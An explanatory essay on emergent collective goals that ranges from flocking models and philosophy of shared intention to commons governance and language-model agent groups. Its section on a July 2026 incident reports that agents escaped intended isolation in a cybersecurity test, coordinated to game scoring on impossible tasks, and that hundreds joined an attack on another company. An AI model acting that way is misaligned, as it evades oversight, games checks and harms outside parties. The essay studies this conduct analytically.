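Heins and colleagues write that these patterns emerge "without explicitly building behavioral rules or goals into individual agents". Whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal. The agents have no destination, but the expected distance acts as a target for each agent. Waade and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the earlier study, call it a "goal prior".

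In *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025) built more into their agents. They placed 100 simulated birds on a grid, each facing in one of four directions and watching its eight nearest neighbours. Each bird's internal model contains three rules first written for computer animation: match your neighbours' movement, avoid collisions and stay close to the group. The birds also prefer to keep seeing their neighbours in the same state. They start with random headings and gradually line up.

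In both studies, the modellers built in the tendency to keep a certain distance or match neighbours, but a group can settle on a common direction that nobody chose. This direction is the best candidate for an emergent goal. By the informal test, however, it counts as an as-if goal only if the group returns to it after a disturbance.

Neither study tests this directly. Heins and colleagues disturbed between 1 and 25 members of a group of 50 with false signals that resembled an approaching predator. They measured how far the group turned, not whether it later returned to its old course. Groups turned further when their members could adjust their internal models as they went along. That may be useful when a predator really is approaching, but it is nearly the opposite of holding a course. The researchers left out trials in which the group had broken apart.

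Maisto and colleagues introduced a predator for one time step early in the simulation and again after a large flock had formed. Birds that sensed it fled in random directions, and their alarm spread to their neighbours. The birds recovered from the first attack and lined up, so the group restores its alignment, but every bird already had a rule to match its neighbours. The second attack broke up the flock faster than the first had disrupted the less organised birds. The researchers interpret this as a sign that information spreads more efficiently in a flock.

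In a separate test, Heins and colleagues did give some agents a destination. In groups of 30, some members could sense a target 10 units away and expected to reach it. A trial succeeded if the whole group came within 0.25 units of the target in 15 seconds without breaking up. Groups succeeded more often when more members knew about the target, and did best when members gave one another a moderate amount of attention. Agents that focused too much on their neighbours missed the informed members' guidance, while those that focused too little on them lost contact with the group.

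This test shows how uninformed agents can come to serve a goal that only some members hold. Like Kaufmann and colleagues' model, it provides limited evidence on whether collective goals can emerge, because the researchers chose the target and then measured success by it.

### Does the flock know something?

Maisto and colleagues claim that their flock has a form of joint agency and collective knowledge. Their evidence for collective knowledge is synergy, the information that two sources provide together but neither provides alone. Suppose two birds face the same way when the predator is in the north and opposite ways when it is in the south. If each bird's heading is random, one heading gives no information about where the predator is, but comparing the two headings shows whether it is in the north or the south.

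The researchers calculated synergy for all 4,950 pairs of birds across 1,000 simulations, using the quarter of the grid where the predator had appeared. Average synergy over all pairs was statistically significant only after the second attack, when there was a large flock. Synergy between immediate neighbours was significant after both attacks.

This is good evidence that a flock's headings together contain information that no single bird's heading contains. It doesn't show that the flock uses this information to achieve anything. The birds flee at random, the predator catches nobody, and no outcome in the model is better or worse for the flock. Maisto and colleagues distinguish collective outcomes in simple systems from collective action by people who intend the result. Information about a predator's location would help a flock pursue a goal such as survival, but a group can carry information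 without having a goal.

Maisto and colleagues' evidence for joint agency is a Markov blanket around the flock. This is a statistical boundary, and once its state is known, what happens inside it gives no further information about what happens outside. To find the boundary, they recorded how often each pair of birds faced the same way and used this to sort the birds into two communities. They then assigned the birds closest to the dividing line, typically 10 to 20 per cent, to the boundary. Such a cut-off will always place some birds in a boundary, so finding a boundary is weak evidence that the flock has become an agent.

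### Treating the group as one agent

Waade and colleagues took the more direct approach of fitting a model of a single agent to a group's behaviour, as a psychologist might fit one to a person's choices. The group repeatedly chose among three options. One option produced a particular outcome 80 per cent of the time, and the other two produced it 20 per cent of the time. One member passed the results to 4, 8, 16 or 100 others, who each voted for an option, and another member turned the votes into the group's choice.

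The researchers gave every voter a preference for the same outcome and accurate knowledge of the odds, but they assigned no target to the group as a whole. They also fixed the group's structure and voting rule, then estimated how consistently the group chose the best option for getting the preferred outcome.

When the group chose each option with a probability equal to its share of the vote, it was exactly as consistent as its members if they were all equally consistent. If their consistency varied, the group's was close to their average, though generally somewhat lower. Always choosing the option with the most votes made the group much more consistent. Suppose each of 100 voters picks the best option half the time and each of two other options a quarter of the time. Under the first rule, the group will also choose the best option half the time, but under the second it will do so more than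 99 per cent of the time.

The group can therefore pursue a preference more reliably than its members do, but the modellers gave that preference to every voter. When Waade and colleagues instead gave the voters conflicting preferences, the votes partly cancelled out and the group behaved much more erratically. No new collective preference appeared, but the method would have had difficulty detecting one because the researchers gave the fitted model the original preference and estimated only how consistently the group acted on it.

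Waade and colleagues point out that an agent with no preference behaves just like one that acts on its preference very inconsistently, because both choose more or less at random. The group with conflicting members might have had a weak goal, a different goal or none. To find out which, researchers would have to estimate the group's preference as well as its consistency.

Waade and colleagues also suggest that if every member fulfils its preferences, the group should act as if it were fulfilling a preference of its own. In the pairs on the ring, the weak agent became better at reaching its targets with theory of mind alone, but the system's score did not improve. The suggestion could still be right, because Kaufmann and colleagues had chosen that score in advance, whereas a preference inferred from where the agents went would have included the private targets as well as the shared one.

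## Goals that groups set for themselves

In Waade and colleagues' model, the modellers set the voters' preference, and the group could vary only in how reliably it acted on that preference. People can also decide together what to aim for and then hold one another to the decision. For example, a village might limit the number of cows on its common pasture and fine anyone who sends too many. The villagers would have chosen this goal themselves, and deliberately.

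### Planning together and committing together

Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds shared intention out of the ordinary plans of individuals. Suppose two friends share an intention to travel to Boston together. In his account, five conditions are enough for this:

1. Each friend intends that the two of them travel together.
2. Each intends that the other's intention help to bring the trip about. A friend who plans to throw the other into the boot of the car fails this condition.
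3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way.
4. Each will normally keep the intention if the other does, and drop it if the other does.
5. All of this is out in the open between them.

These conditions keep the friends working toward their shared goal with nobody in charge. If one can't manage the luggage, the other has a reason to help, because each intends that both arrive. They can have different motives for going. Bratman offers the conditions as sufficient, and allows that other psychological mechanisms could have the same effect.

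In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) starts from commitment instead of plans. She holds that two people have a collective goal when they are jointly committed to endorse it "as a body", which means acting as far as possible like a single person who endorses it. In her example, Marta and José are walking to the bank together. If José stops halfway, Marta has the standing to demand that he carry on, but a passer-by does not.

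Gilbert holds that getting to the bank can remain Marta and José's collective goal even when neither of them wants it. Marta may secretly plan to start a quarrel so that they turn back, while José plans to complain about his knee. In that case, neither has the intention that Bratman's first condition requires.

Bratman doubts that acting together always creates obligations. Four musicians who insist that they owe one another nothing can still play a string quartet. He also asks whether people who commit torture together are obliged to continue. Gilbert answers that the obligations she means are not moral, so partners in a crime have the standing to make demands of each other even when they ought not to make them.

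Butterfill (2025) argues that different theories of shared intention are correct about different cases, and that seems right here. Bratman's account suits friends and musicians, whose goal lasts as long as they want it. Gilbert's account suits groups that bind their members, because one member cannot cancel the goal by changing their mind. On her account, people can also commit in advance to whatever a particular member decides. A captain can then set a goal that the crew never discussed, using authority the crew gave them.

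### Asking what "we" should do

Agreeing on a goal takes some conversation, but people often pursue a common aim without any. The two colleagues with the old filing system, described earlier, each earn 2 if both use the new system, 1 if both use the old one, and nothing if they choose differently. Game theorists call this Hi-Lo. Standard game theory can't show that they should choose the new system, even though that looks like the obvious choice.

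Each colleague asks, "What should I do?", and the answer depends on what the other will do. If one colleague thinks the other will choose the new system with probability p, the new system is worth 2p and the old one 1 − p, so the new one is better whenever p is above one third. But the other colleague's choice depends on the same kind of guess. Knowing that both are rational doesn't give either of them a value for p, and if each expects the other to choose the old system, both do best to choose it. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, conclude that no valid chain of reasoning leads from the players' rationality to the better outcome.

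The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden separately developed a theory of team reasoning, in which the players ask, "What should we do?" A player who reasons this way takes three steps:

1. List the combinations of choices open to the pair. Here there are four.
2. Find the combination that best serves the pair's objective. Both using the new system gives each of them 2, which is better than any alternative.
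3. Do one's own part in that combination.

The player no longer has to guess p. In the simplest version, though, both players must know that they see themselves as a team, that they want the same thing, and that one combination is best. Each must also know that the other knows this.

Caring about the group does not replace this reasoning. Gold and Sugden show why with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose both players now care only about the average of their two payoffs. That average is 8 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 6 if neither does. A player who expects the other to defect still does best by defecting, since 6 is more than 5. This turns the dilemma into a version of Hi-Lo, in which both players can still get stuck defecting, for the same reason that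 the two robots never start lifting their table.

Bacharach and Sugden disagree about how people come to reason as a team. For Bacharach it is a matter of how they happen to see the situation, much as people see the same drawing as a duck or a rabbit. The prisoner's dilemma can look like a problem "for us" or like a chance to be double-crossed. Let ω be the probability that a player sees it as a problem for "us", and suppose that anyone who does not will defect. If everyone who does see it that way cooperates, the average payoff in Gold and Sugden's example is

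8ω² + 5 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)² = 6 − 2ω + 4ω²

Cooperating gives them more than the 6 they would get from defecting only if ω is above one half. A team-minded player should therefore cooperate when such players are common enough, and otherwise defect for the team's sake. For Sugden, team reasoning is a choice, and people need some assurance that others have made it too. A public promise or long experience of how people in a community behave can provide this assurance.

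The behaviour the theory predicts is common. Gold, in *Team Reasoning*, cites experiments in which 54 of 56 people chose the better option in Hi-Lo. In prisoner's dilemmas that people play once, anonymously and for money, typically 40 to 50 per cent cooperate. Neither figure shows that people used team reasoning. Cooperators may be kind, and a player in Hi-Lo who expects others to pick the option with the biggest number will pick it too. Experimenters have tried to separate the explanations by making coordination harder, for instance by adding options or giving the two players unequal payoffs, and Gold describes the results as mixed. *Testing team reasoning* reports that identifying with a group is related to success in coordination games, which supports the theory but doesn't rule out other explanations.

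Team reasoning is also a partial model of collective goals, because the theorist supplies the team's objective. This hardly matters in Hi-Lo, where both players rank the outcomes the same way, but it matters when their interests conflict. Suppose a pair can have 4 each, or 9 for one and nothing for the other, and each can be sure of 1 by working alone. A team that maximises the average chooses the second outcome. Sugden's later work treats team reasoning as cooperation for mutual advantage, which excludes that outcome because one member would do better alone. The three steps don't specify which objective the pair should adopt.

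### When members' views do not add up

A group can choose its own objective by majority vote. This works for a single question but can fail for several connected ones. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) gives the example of three judges deciding whether a defendant must pay for an injury. The defendant is legally liable only if their negligence caused the harm and they had a duty of care towards the victim.

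| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did negligence cause the harm? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was there a duty of care? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the defendant liable? | No | No | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority's are not. If the court votes on the verdict, the defendant goes free. If it votes on the two premises and applies the law to the results, the defendant is liable. The choice of voting method therefore decides the case, as Kornhauser and Sager (2004) point out. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. In another of his examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. A majority accepts each of three premises: the danger is serious, the equipment would work, and the loss of pay is bearable. But each worker rejects one of the premises, so all three oppose the purchase.

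People who don't argue from shared premises run into the same problem over time. Suppose an association of three residents decides, at different points in a year, whether to hold fees steady, repair the roof and keep the gardener. It can afford any two but not all three. The first resident would give up the gardener, the second the roof repair and the third the steady fees, so each proposal has two votes out of three. If the association votes on each one as it comes up, it will commit itself to a budget that doesn't balance.

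It can avoid this by letting its first two decisions settle the third, but then the order of business determines the outcome:

| First two decisions | What the association must then give up | Whose plan this is |
|---|---|---|
| Steady fees, roof | The gardener | The first resident's |
| Steady fees, gardener | The roof | The second resident's |
| Roof, gardener | Steady fees | The third resident's |

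Whoever sets the agenda can pick the winner, and each possible result overrides a majority on one question.

List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no procedure for deciding connected questions like these can meet all four of the following requirements: (1) accept any consistent views the members may hold, (2) give every member equal weight, (3) decide each question in the same way and only by the members' views on it, and (4) always produce complete and consistent answers. A court that derives its verdict from the judges' votes on the premises gives up the third requirement, because it ignores their views on the verdict itself.

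Pettit infers that a group with a purpose needs a procedure that keeps its decisions consistent over time, even if this sometimes means overruling its members. The group may let earlier decisions settle a new question, or it may go back and change one of them. He also argues that a group which does this has a mind of its own. Even if one doubts that claim, the group's goal still depends on both its members' views and its procedure, so it cannot be inferred from the views alone.

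### Hardin, Ostrom and the commons

Even after the residents have decided to repair the roof, each would be better off if the others paid for it. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this kind of temptation famous in his 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*. A herder who adds an animal to a shared pasture gets all the profit from it, while all the herders share the loss of grass. Each herder therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

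Hardin did not think appeals to conscience would help. Writing mainly about population growth, he argued that people who respond to a call for restraint will have fewer children than people who ignore it, so restraint will die out. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of the people affected, and his models were taxes and parking fines. Few people enjoy paying them, but most accept them because they know a voluntary system would favour those without a conscience.

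This leaves open who does the coercing. Hardin later wrote that a Leviathan, the all-powerful ruler in Thomas Hobbes's political theory, was needed, and many readers concluded that a commons needs either a government to run it or private owners to divide it up. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom disputed this in her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*. One of her arguments is that an outside authority may not know enough to fine the right people. Suppose two herders earn 10 each if both limit their herds and nothing if neither does. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. A fine of 2 for overgrazing solves the problem if the authority never makes a mistake. But suppose it fines only 70 per cent of those who overgraze, and wrongly fines 30 per cent of those who don't. When the other herder shows restraint, overgrazing earns 11 − 1.4 = 9.6 and restraint earns 10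 − 0.6 = 9.4, so herders again have a reason to overgraze. The fine works only if the authority is right more than 75 per cent of the time.

The herders themselves may know much better who is cheating. Ostrom collected cases in which the users of a commons had governed it for generations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The official who enforced it kept half of the fines, which gave him a reason to look for violations. On irrigation canals where farmers take turns, monitoring takes little effort because the next farmer in line is usually waiting nearby for the water and will notice at once if the current turn runs over.

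Ostrom found eight features, which she called design principles, that the lasting institutions shared:

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | People know who may use the resource and where it ends |
| Fit with local conditions | Limits on use suit the place, and duties match benefits |
| Collective choice | Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them |
| Monitoring | Those who check on users are users themselves or answer to them |
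| Graduated sanctions | A first offence brings a small penalty, and repeated ones bring larger penalties |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply |
| Recognition | Outside governments respect the users' right to make rules |
| Nested layers | In large systems, small groups work within bigger ones |

Where several of these were missing, users usually failed. At Bodrum in Turkey, local boats, trawlers and tourist charters competed for the same fish and had no effective way to agree on rules. At Mawelle in Sri Lanka, fishers took turns casting their nets from the beach, but national politics hindered enforcement of a limit on the number of nets. People kept buying nets until the returns no longer covered the cost. Commons are also at risk when the number of users or the value of the catch changes faster than people can rewrite their rules, or when users don't expect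 to stay long enough to benefit from restraint.

Ostrom's evidence refutes the claim that users can never govern a commons, and Hardin later conceded that he should have written about the "unmanaged" commons. It doesn't show how often users succeed, because she looked for institutions that had already lasted and compared them with fewer failures. Her cases were also fairly small, with between 50 and 15,000 people who depended heavily on the resource. Hardin's worry remains more plausible for the atmosphere, where billions of people would have to watch one another. Even in the small cases, users relied on mutually agreed coercion rather than goodwill, much as Hardin had proposed, but usually without an outside authority to enforce the rules.

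### Moving to the group that punishes

Field cases can't show whether people would choose a system of punishment if they could easily avoid it. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested this in an experiment that they published in 2006, and which forms the first chapter of Gürerk (2007), *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*. They divided 84 people into seven populations of 12, and each population played 30 rounds. A round had three stages:

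1. Each player chose one of two communities, one with sanctions and one without.
2. Each player received 20 tokens and played the public goods game, again with a factor of 1.6, with everyone in the same community.
3. Each player received another 20 tokens. Members of the community with sanctions could spend these on one another. A token spent on punishment took three tokens from its target, and a token spent on a reward gave its target one.

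Players then saw what each person in both communities had contributed and earned, but not their names. A player earned 52 tokens in a round if everyone in the community contributed everything and nobody punished anyone, and 40 if nobody contributed.

| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of players, first round | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| Average contribution, first round | 12.7 | 7.3 |
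| Average payoff, first round | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Share of players, last round | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| Average contribution, last round | 19.4 | 0 |

Most people avoided the community with sanctions at first, and early earnings seemed to justify their choice. Its members contributed more but lost so much to punishment that they earned less. Players who contributed 5 tokens or fewer earned 30.2 there, compared with 49.7 in the other community. The punishment came largely from a small minority. About 13 to 16 per cent of all players both contributed heavily and punished others from the start.

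Those few changed the payoffs for everyone else. From the fifth round on, people who contributed heavily under sanctions earned more than free riders in the other community, where contributions were collapsing. Players began moving to the community with sanctions. When they switched, 80 per cent raised their contribution, and 27 per cent went straight from giving nothing to giving everything.

Self-interest explains why newcomers contributed, but not why they punished. Punishing is itself a social dilemma, because everyone benefits when a free rider reforms but only the punisher pays. A selfish newcomer would therefore have left it to others. Yet 63 per cent of the players punished others immediately after moving, which Gürerk and his co-authors interpret as conformity to the local norm.

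The norm also became cheap to follow. In a community of 12 where everybody else contributes, a player who keeps all 20 tokens gains 17.3, because their share of the pot shrinks. Six other members can cancel that gain by spending one token each. As offenders became rare, even this spending mostly stopped, and in the last ten rounds contributors who punished earned 98.7 per cent as much as contributors who didn't.

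Rewards did little to sustain cooperation. In a follow-up, Gürerk offered some players a community that could only punish and others a community that could only reward. The punishing community did as well as the original, while cooperation in the rewarding community started fairly high and then decayed. A reward has to be paid every time somebody cooperates, whereas a credible threat of punishment costs nothing as long as people comply.

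The result from seven populations could have been due to chance, so Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries. The main results met all of their criteria in five of the seven laboratories. In the other two, Oxford and Warsaw, the community with sanctions had an earnings advantage too small to be statistically reliable, and in Oxford only 64 per cent of players ended up in that community. Valencia met the criteria, but players under sanctions there contributed only about half of their tokens in the last round. The initial reluctance to join the community with sanctions did not reappear, since more than half of the players in every laboratory chose it in the first round.

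Lo Iacono and colleagues warn against extending the result to other cultures or other prices of punishment. The price probably matters a lot. If each token spent on punishment had removed only one token instead of three, it would have taken 18 tokens to cancel the free rider's gain, and the early punishers might have given up before anybody joined them.

### Emergent for the group, imposed on the member

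The experimenters supplied two sets of rules, a cheap way to punish, full information about who earned what, and free movement between communities. They did not tell anyone to contribute or to punish. Players in one community settled on full contribution as the standard and punished people who fell short, and nearly everyone ended up in that community. The standard therefore emerged from the players, but the experimenters designed the institution that made it enforceable. Ostrom's villagers are better evidence that groups can create such institutions themselves, because they wrote the rules they followed.

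In both cases, whether the goal is "emergent" or "imposed" depends on whether one takes the point of view of the group or of an individual member. The limit on cows in Törbel emerged from the village, since no lord or government set it. But it was imposed, with a fine, on a villager who wanted to send one more cow, and it was imposed on anyone born there after 1517, who never agreed to it. A resident whom the association outvotes also has the group's decision imposed on them.

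The origin of a rule still matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that laws everybody makes together have a different status from laws one person dictates. People who govern themselves can also change a rule when it stops working, and they often know things that an outside ruler would have to find out. But self-government usually depends on higher authorities too, as the fishers of Mawelle discovered when national politics interfered with their limit on nets.

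A group that can enforce its rules may still enforce bad ones. Eleven players who spend one token each can take 33 tokens from the twelfth for breaking any rule, including a rule against contributing. In the experiment, members would have left a community with such a rule, because they could see that others were earning more and could move after every round. A villager who would have to give up a house and a herd cannot leave so easily, so a bad rule can last much longer in a village.

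## What groups of language-model agents do

The villagers of Törbel knew who belonged to their group and could discuss what its goals should be. Researchers who build groups of language-model agents can control how much the agents know. They have given agents a target for the whole group, a share in a common resource, a single partner, or no hint that other agents exist. The less they tell the agents, the harder it is to attribute the group's behavior to the instructions.

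### A target for the whole group

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) gave ten agents a common target but no way to talk to one another. Each agent named a whole number, and the group succeeded when the numbers added up to a hidden total. After each round, the agents learned only whether their sum was too high or too low. They did not know what the others had guessed or how many others there were.

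Agents that all reason alike do badly at this game. Suppose the hidden total is 253. If all ten agents guess 25, their sum is 250, which is too low. If they all move up to 26, the sum is 260, which is too high, and they can alternate between the two forever. To hit 253, three agents must move up while the other seven stay at 25, and nobody can tell them which three. Groups of people solve the game by settling into different roles.

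Riedl ran 200 groups of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agents under each of three sets of instructions. The first contained only the rules. The second added a persona for each agent, with an occupation, a personality and values. The third kept the personas and also asked each agent to think about what the others might do. Riedl used this request to prompt theory of mind, which Kaufmann and colleagues had represented as a number in their model.

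Agents with personas differed more consistently in how high they guessed, and with the added request they differed even more. Riedl also measured how well the current guesses of three agents predict the group's next error. In groups with only the rules or personas, the guesses had almost no predictive value, which Riedl interprets as a failure to settle into a coordinated pattern. In groups with the added request, the guesses did help predict the error, and Riedl describes these groups as stable, integrated and goal-directed.

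However, they were not significantly better at finding the number. Groups tended to succeed when their members both shared information and complemented one another, but neither quality helped on its own. The evidence that individual groups had any synergy is also weak. On one test, about 3.5 per cent of groups passed a threshold that 5 per cent should pass by chance, although the results pooled across groups were highly significant. Agents running on Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before answering, sometimes got stuck in endless loops when thinking about others.

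Riedl gave the agents their target and, in the prompt, suggested that they consider other agents. The agents themselves produced a division of labour, so the experiment is only a partial model of how collective goals emerge. It shows that a group can have a goal from the start and still not act as a unit, and that rewording the prompt can change this.

### Private harvests from a shared pool

In commons games, agents know that they share a resource, but each can pursue its own harvest. The best-known version for language models is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes GovSim's agents as playing fishermen who alternate between choosing their catch and talking. The game lasts 12 months unless the stock collapses first.

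*Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a version without conversation, in which the incentives are easy to calculate. The pool holds up to 100 units. In each round, every agent privately decides how much to take, and whatever is left doubles, up to that limit. The pool collapses if it falls below 5 units. Each agent is told to maximise its own harvest over the long run.

Suppose there are five agents. If each takes 10 units a round, 50 remain and the pool refills, so after 12 rounds each agent has 120. If one agent takes all 60 units that the others leave in the first round, the pool is gone and that agent ends with 60. An agent whose only aim is a large harvest for itself does better by holding back, as long as the others do too and the game is not about to end. If it expects the others to empty the pool, it does best by taking as much as it can.

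Selfish agents can preserve a shared resource for the same reason that selfish commuters can agree to stay off a harmful road. A lasting fishery is therefore weak evidence that the agents have a common aim, and a collapse may only mean that they failed to look ahead. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a small fraction of the models in the original GovSim study sustained the resource, and most of the others failed because they could not reason about long-term consequences. Later researchers got better results by having agents consider those consequences explicitly.

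More recent models still have trouble with some versions of GovSim. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a version in which agents can also change the institutions that govern them. In one of its games, groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 10.8 rounds on average and groups of GPT-5.4 Mini 10.2, but groups of Qwen 3.5 Flash lasted only 2.8. No model averaged more than 1.6 surviving agents. Larger models did not always last longer, since Mistral Small 4 slightly outlasted Mistral Large 3. Most of these agents did not survive even though they could change the rules, an ability that helped the farmers and fishers Ostrom studied.

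### One partner at a time

An agent that knows of only one partner cannot have a goal for a whole population. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put agents in this position. They simulated populations of 24 copies of a model and repeatedly paired two at random. Each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they did not.

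Each agent could see its last five games and its score over them. Its instructions were to maximise its own points. They mentioned one other player, but not that this partner changed from game to game or that a population existed.

At first the agents rarely chose the same letter. Several letters then became about equally popular before all the agents settled on the same one. With three of the four models tested, this happened by the 15th round, and the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

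The letter that won was not a matter of pure chance. When the list contained only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. In their second game they were still balanced. By the third, they chose M 56.3 per cent of the time, because they reacted differently to histories that were mirror images of each other:

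- An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time.
- An agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q next only 45.1 per cent of the time.

Small differences like this accumulate as agents meet others who already lean towards M. Testing a single agent before it has played would not reveal the preference.

The researchers then introduced agents that always used the other letter. When there were too few of them, the rest of the population kept its convention, so the convention passes the informal test for an as-if goal. Above a threshold, all the others switched. The threshold ranged from 2 to 67 per cent of the population, depending on the model and on which letter was already in use. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter even when no such agents were introduced.

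Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that any of this is spontaneous. The models probably learned from the scientific literature on such games, so the agents may be repeating known results. Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the instructions and asked what the setup resembled. Most identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful move as the best strategy. Fewer, though still many, predicted that all the players would converge.

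Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that the models were predicting agreement between two players. When asked whether they faced one player or a population, the models always answered one player. If agents followed their own advice and stuck to the first letter that worked, they would prevent general agreement, because different pairs would stick to different letters. The agents also could not work out which letter to choose from knowing the game.

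The reply is convincing about the convention, but the critics have a point about the agents' dispositions. Training had already inclined the models to repeat what worked and to switch after a failure, which they did 99.4 and 97.3 per cent of the time, respectively, in the data on early games. The researchers awarded points for matching, but the population produced the agreement. Matching was best for both partners, so their individual interests did not conflict with agreement.

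### No sign of anyone else

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, told their agents even less. Each run had four copies of one model, and no prompt mentioned other agents, sharing or collaboration. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 and another the digits of 659838. The correct answer for both was the product of the two sums, 34 × 39 = 1,326, but neither agent received the other's number. The remaining two agents had problems they could solve alone.

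Every agent could save and look up notes in a store, which the prompt described as attached to the agent's own workspace. In fact all four used the same one. The prompt also told them to "check your workspace again before submitting". A typical successful run with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, went like this:

1. Each agent looked in the store and found it empty.
2. Each saved its own result, the paired agents under the names C_A and C_B that appeared in their tasks.
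3. The paired agents looked again, saw an entry with the name they were missing, and read it.
4. They multiplied the two numbers and submitted the answer.

A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, so each column of the table gives two counts for GPT-6 Astra, both out of 50 runs.

| Store | Told to check again | One of the pair saved a result | An agent read another's entry | Both of the pair were right |
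|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 49 and 47 |
| Shared | No | 28 and 23 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Private | Yes | 50 and 50 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Private | No | 27 and 20 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

When the agents had the same instructions but private stores instead of a shared one, they never succeeded jointly, so joint success depended on sharing. Removing the instruction to check the store again reduced joint success almost as much. The agents still looked in the store at the start, when it was empty, but none looked again after its partner had saved something. They also saved their own results less often.

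Other models failed instead because their agents rarely saved intermediate results, which left their partners with nothing to find. Claude Sonnet 5 agents saved one in only 9 of 50 runs of the main study, and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents in none of 100. When the researchers put the missing numbers in the store beforehand, both models used them nearly every time. The two versions of the experiment gave considerably different results for a smaller model, GPT-5.4 Mini, partly because of how its replies were formatted.

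Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared medium. Biologists first described it in termites, and it does not require a common aim. The numbers that agents found changed their answers, so one agent's output influenced another. But GPT-6 Astra saved its results equally often whether or not anyone else could read them, which suggests that it was keeping notes for itself. In the main study, 381 paired agents read another's entry, but only 21 of them referred to another party in their written reasoning, and none of those 21 was a GPT-6 Astra agent.

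Agents could also share a store without helping one another. In the run with the digit sums, both of the other agents saved their answers under the name "eighth_term". One of them found 77 there instead of its own 52, decided the saved value was wrong, and submitted 52.

The paired agents thus had a collective goal only in the weakest sense, like people who run to the same shelter in the rain. Abrahamsson and colleagues gave both agents tasks with the same answer, so each agent helped the other by working on its own task. The researchers measured joint success, but nothing indicates that the agents were trying to achieve it together.

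### The July 2026 incident

Agents in a much larger group did come to reason about a common aim. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined an incident that began when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents separate tasks in a cybersecurity test. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and formed joint projects over several days. About 700 went on to join an attack on another company, Hugging Face.

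The projects arose because many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and all of them were trying to get a passing score. A general way to get one would help every agent in that position, so each had its own reason to support the same work. The investigators had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as seeking information about how their work would be scored, and 21 as mentioning helping peers, strengthening the collective or returning a favour. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail.

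Individual advantage does not explain everything the agents did. They freely shared findings that were no use for their own tasks, and some passed on their notes as their runs were ending. The investigators saw little sign of free riding. Some agents risked ruining their own task by taking part in experiments to learn something for the others. Several of these volunteers believed they could no longer pass and so had little to lose, but others hesitated because they still had a large budget for further work.

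Some agents soon began coordinating others, although nobody had appointed leaders. One agent inherited the notes of an earlier agent with the same task and began dividing up the work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Other agents coordinated most of the attack. By then the aim was spreading partly through the group itself, since 25 of the 100 agents that joined cited an assignment or a division of labour. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them, and one gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue.

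Of the groups in this section, this one comes closest to holding a goal jointly. Agents wrote about the "collective", asked for consent to certain plans and sometimes obeyed a veto. When one agent tried to postpone a risky experiment it had promised to carry out, another pressed it to keep its commitment, and it apparently did. Gilbert regards the standing to make such a demand as the mark of a joint commitment. However, a model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of why it acts, and the investigators relied heavily on other language models to read that reasoning.

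### Agents that agree too easily

The agents in the incident had compatible aims. In *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes*, Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego (2026) argue that language models with opposed aims collapse into an agreement that satisfies neither side. If so, such agents can agree on an outcome without sharing a goal.

For this claim they rely mainly on earlier simulations by Chuang and colleagues, and their own results are mixed. In their own simulations, an agent on a retirement-planning website tried to get a visitor to contact a financial adviser, while a second agent played the visitor and resisted in character. When the site agent had only an ordinary prompt, an impatient young professional agreed in 0.6 per cent of conversations and a visitor suspicious of fees agreed in 1.0 per cent. Each of the other four characters agreed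 in at least 90 per cent.

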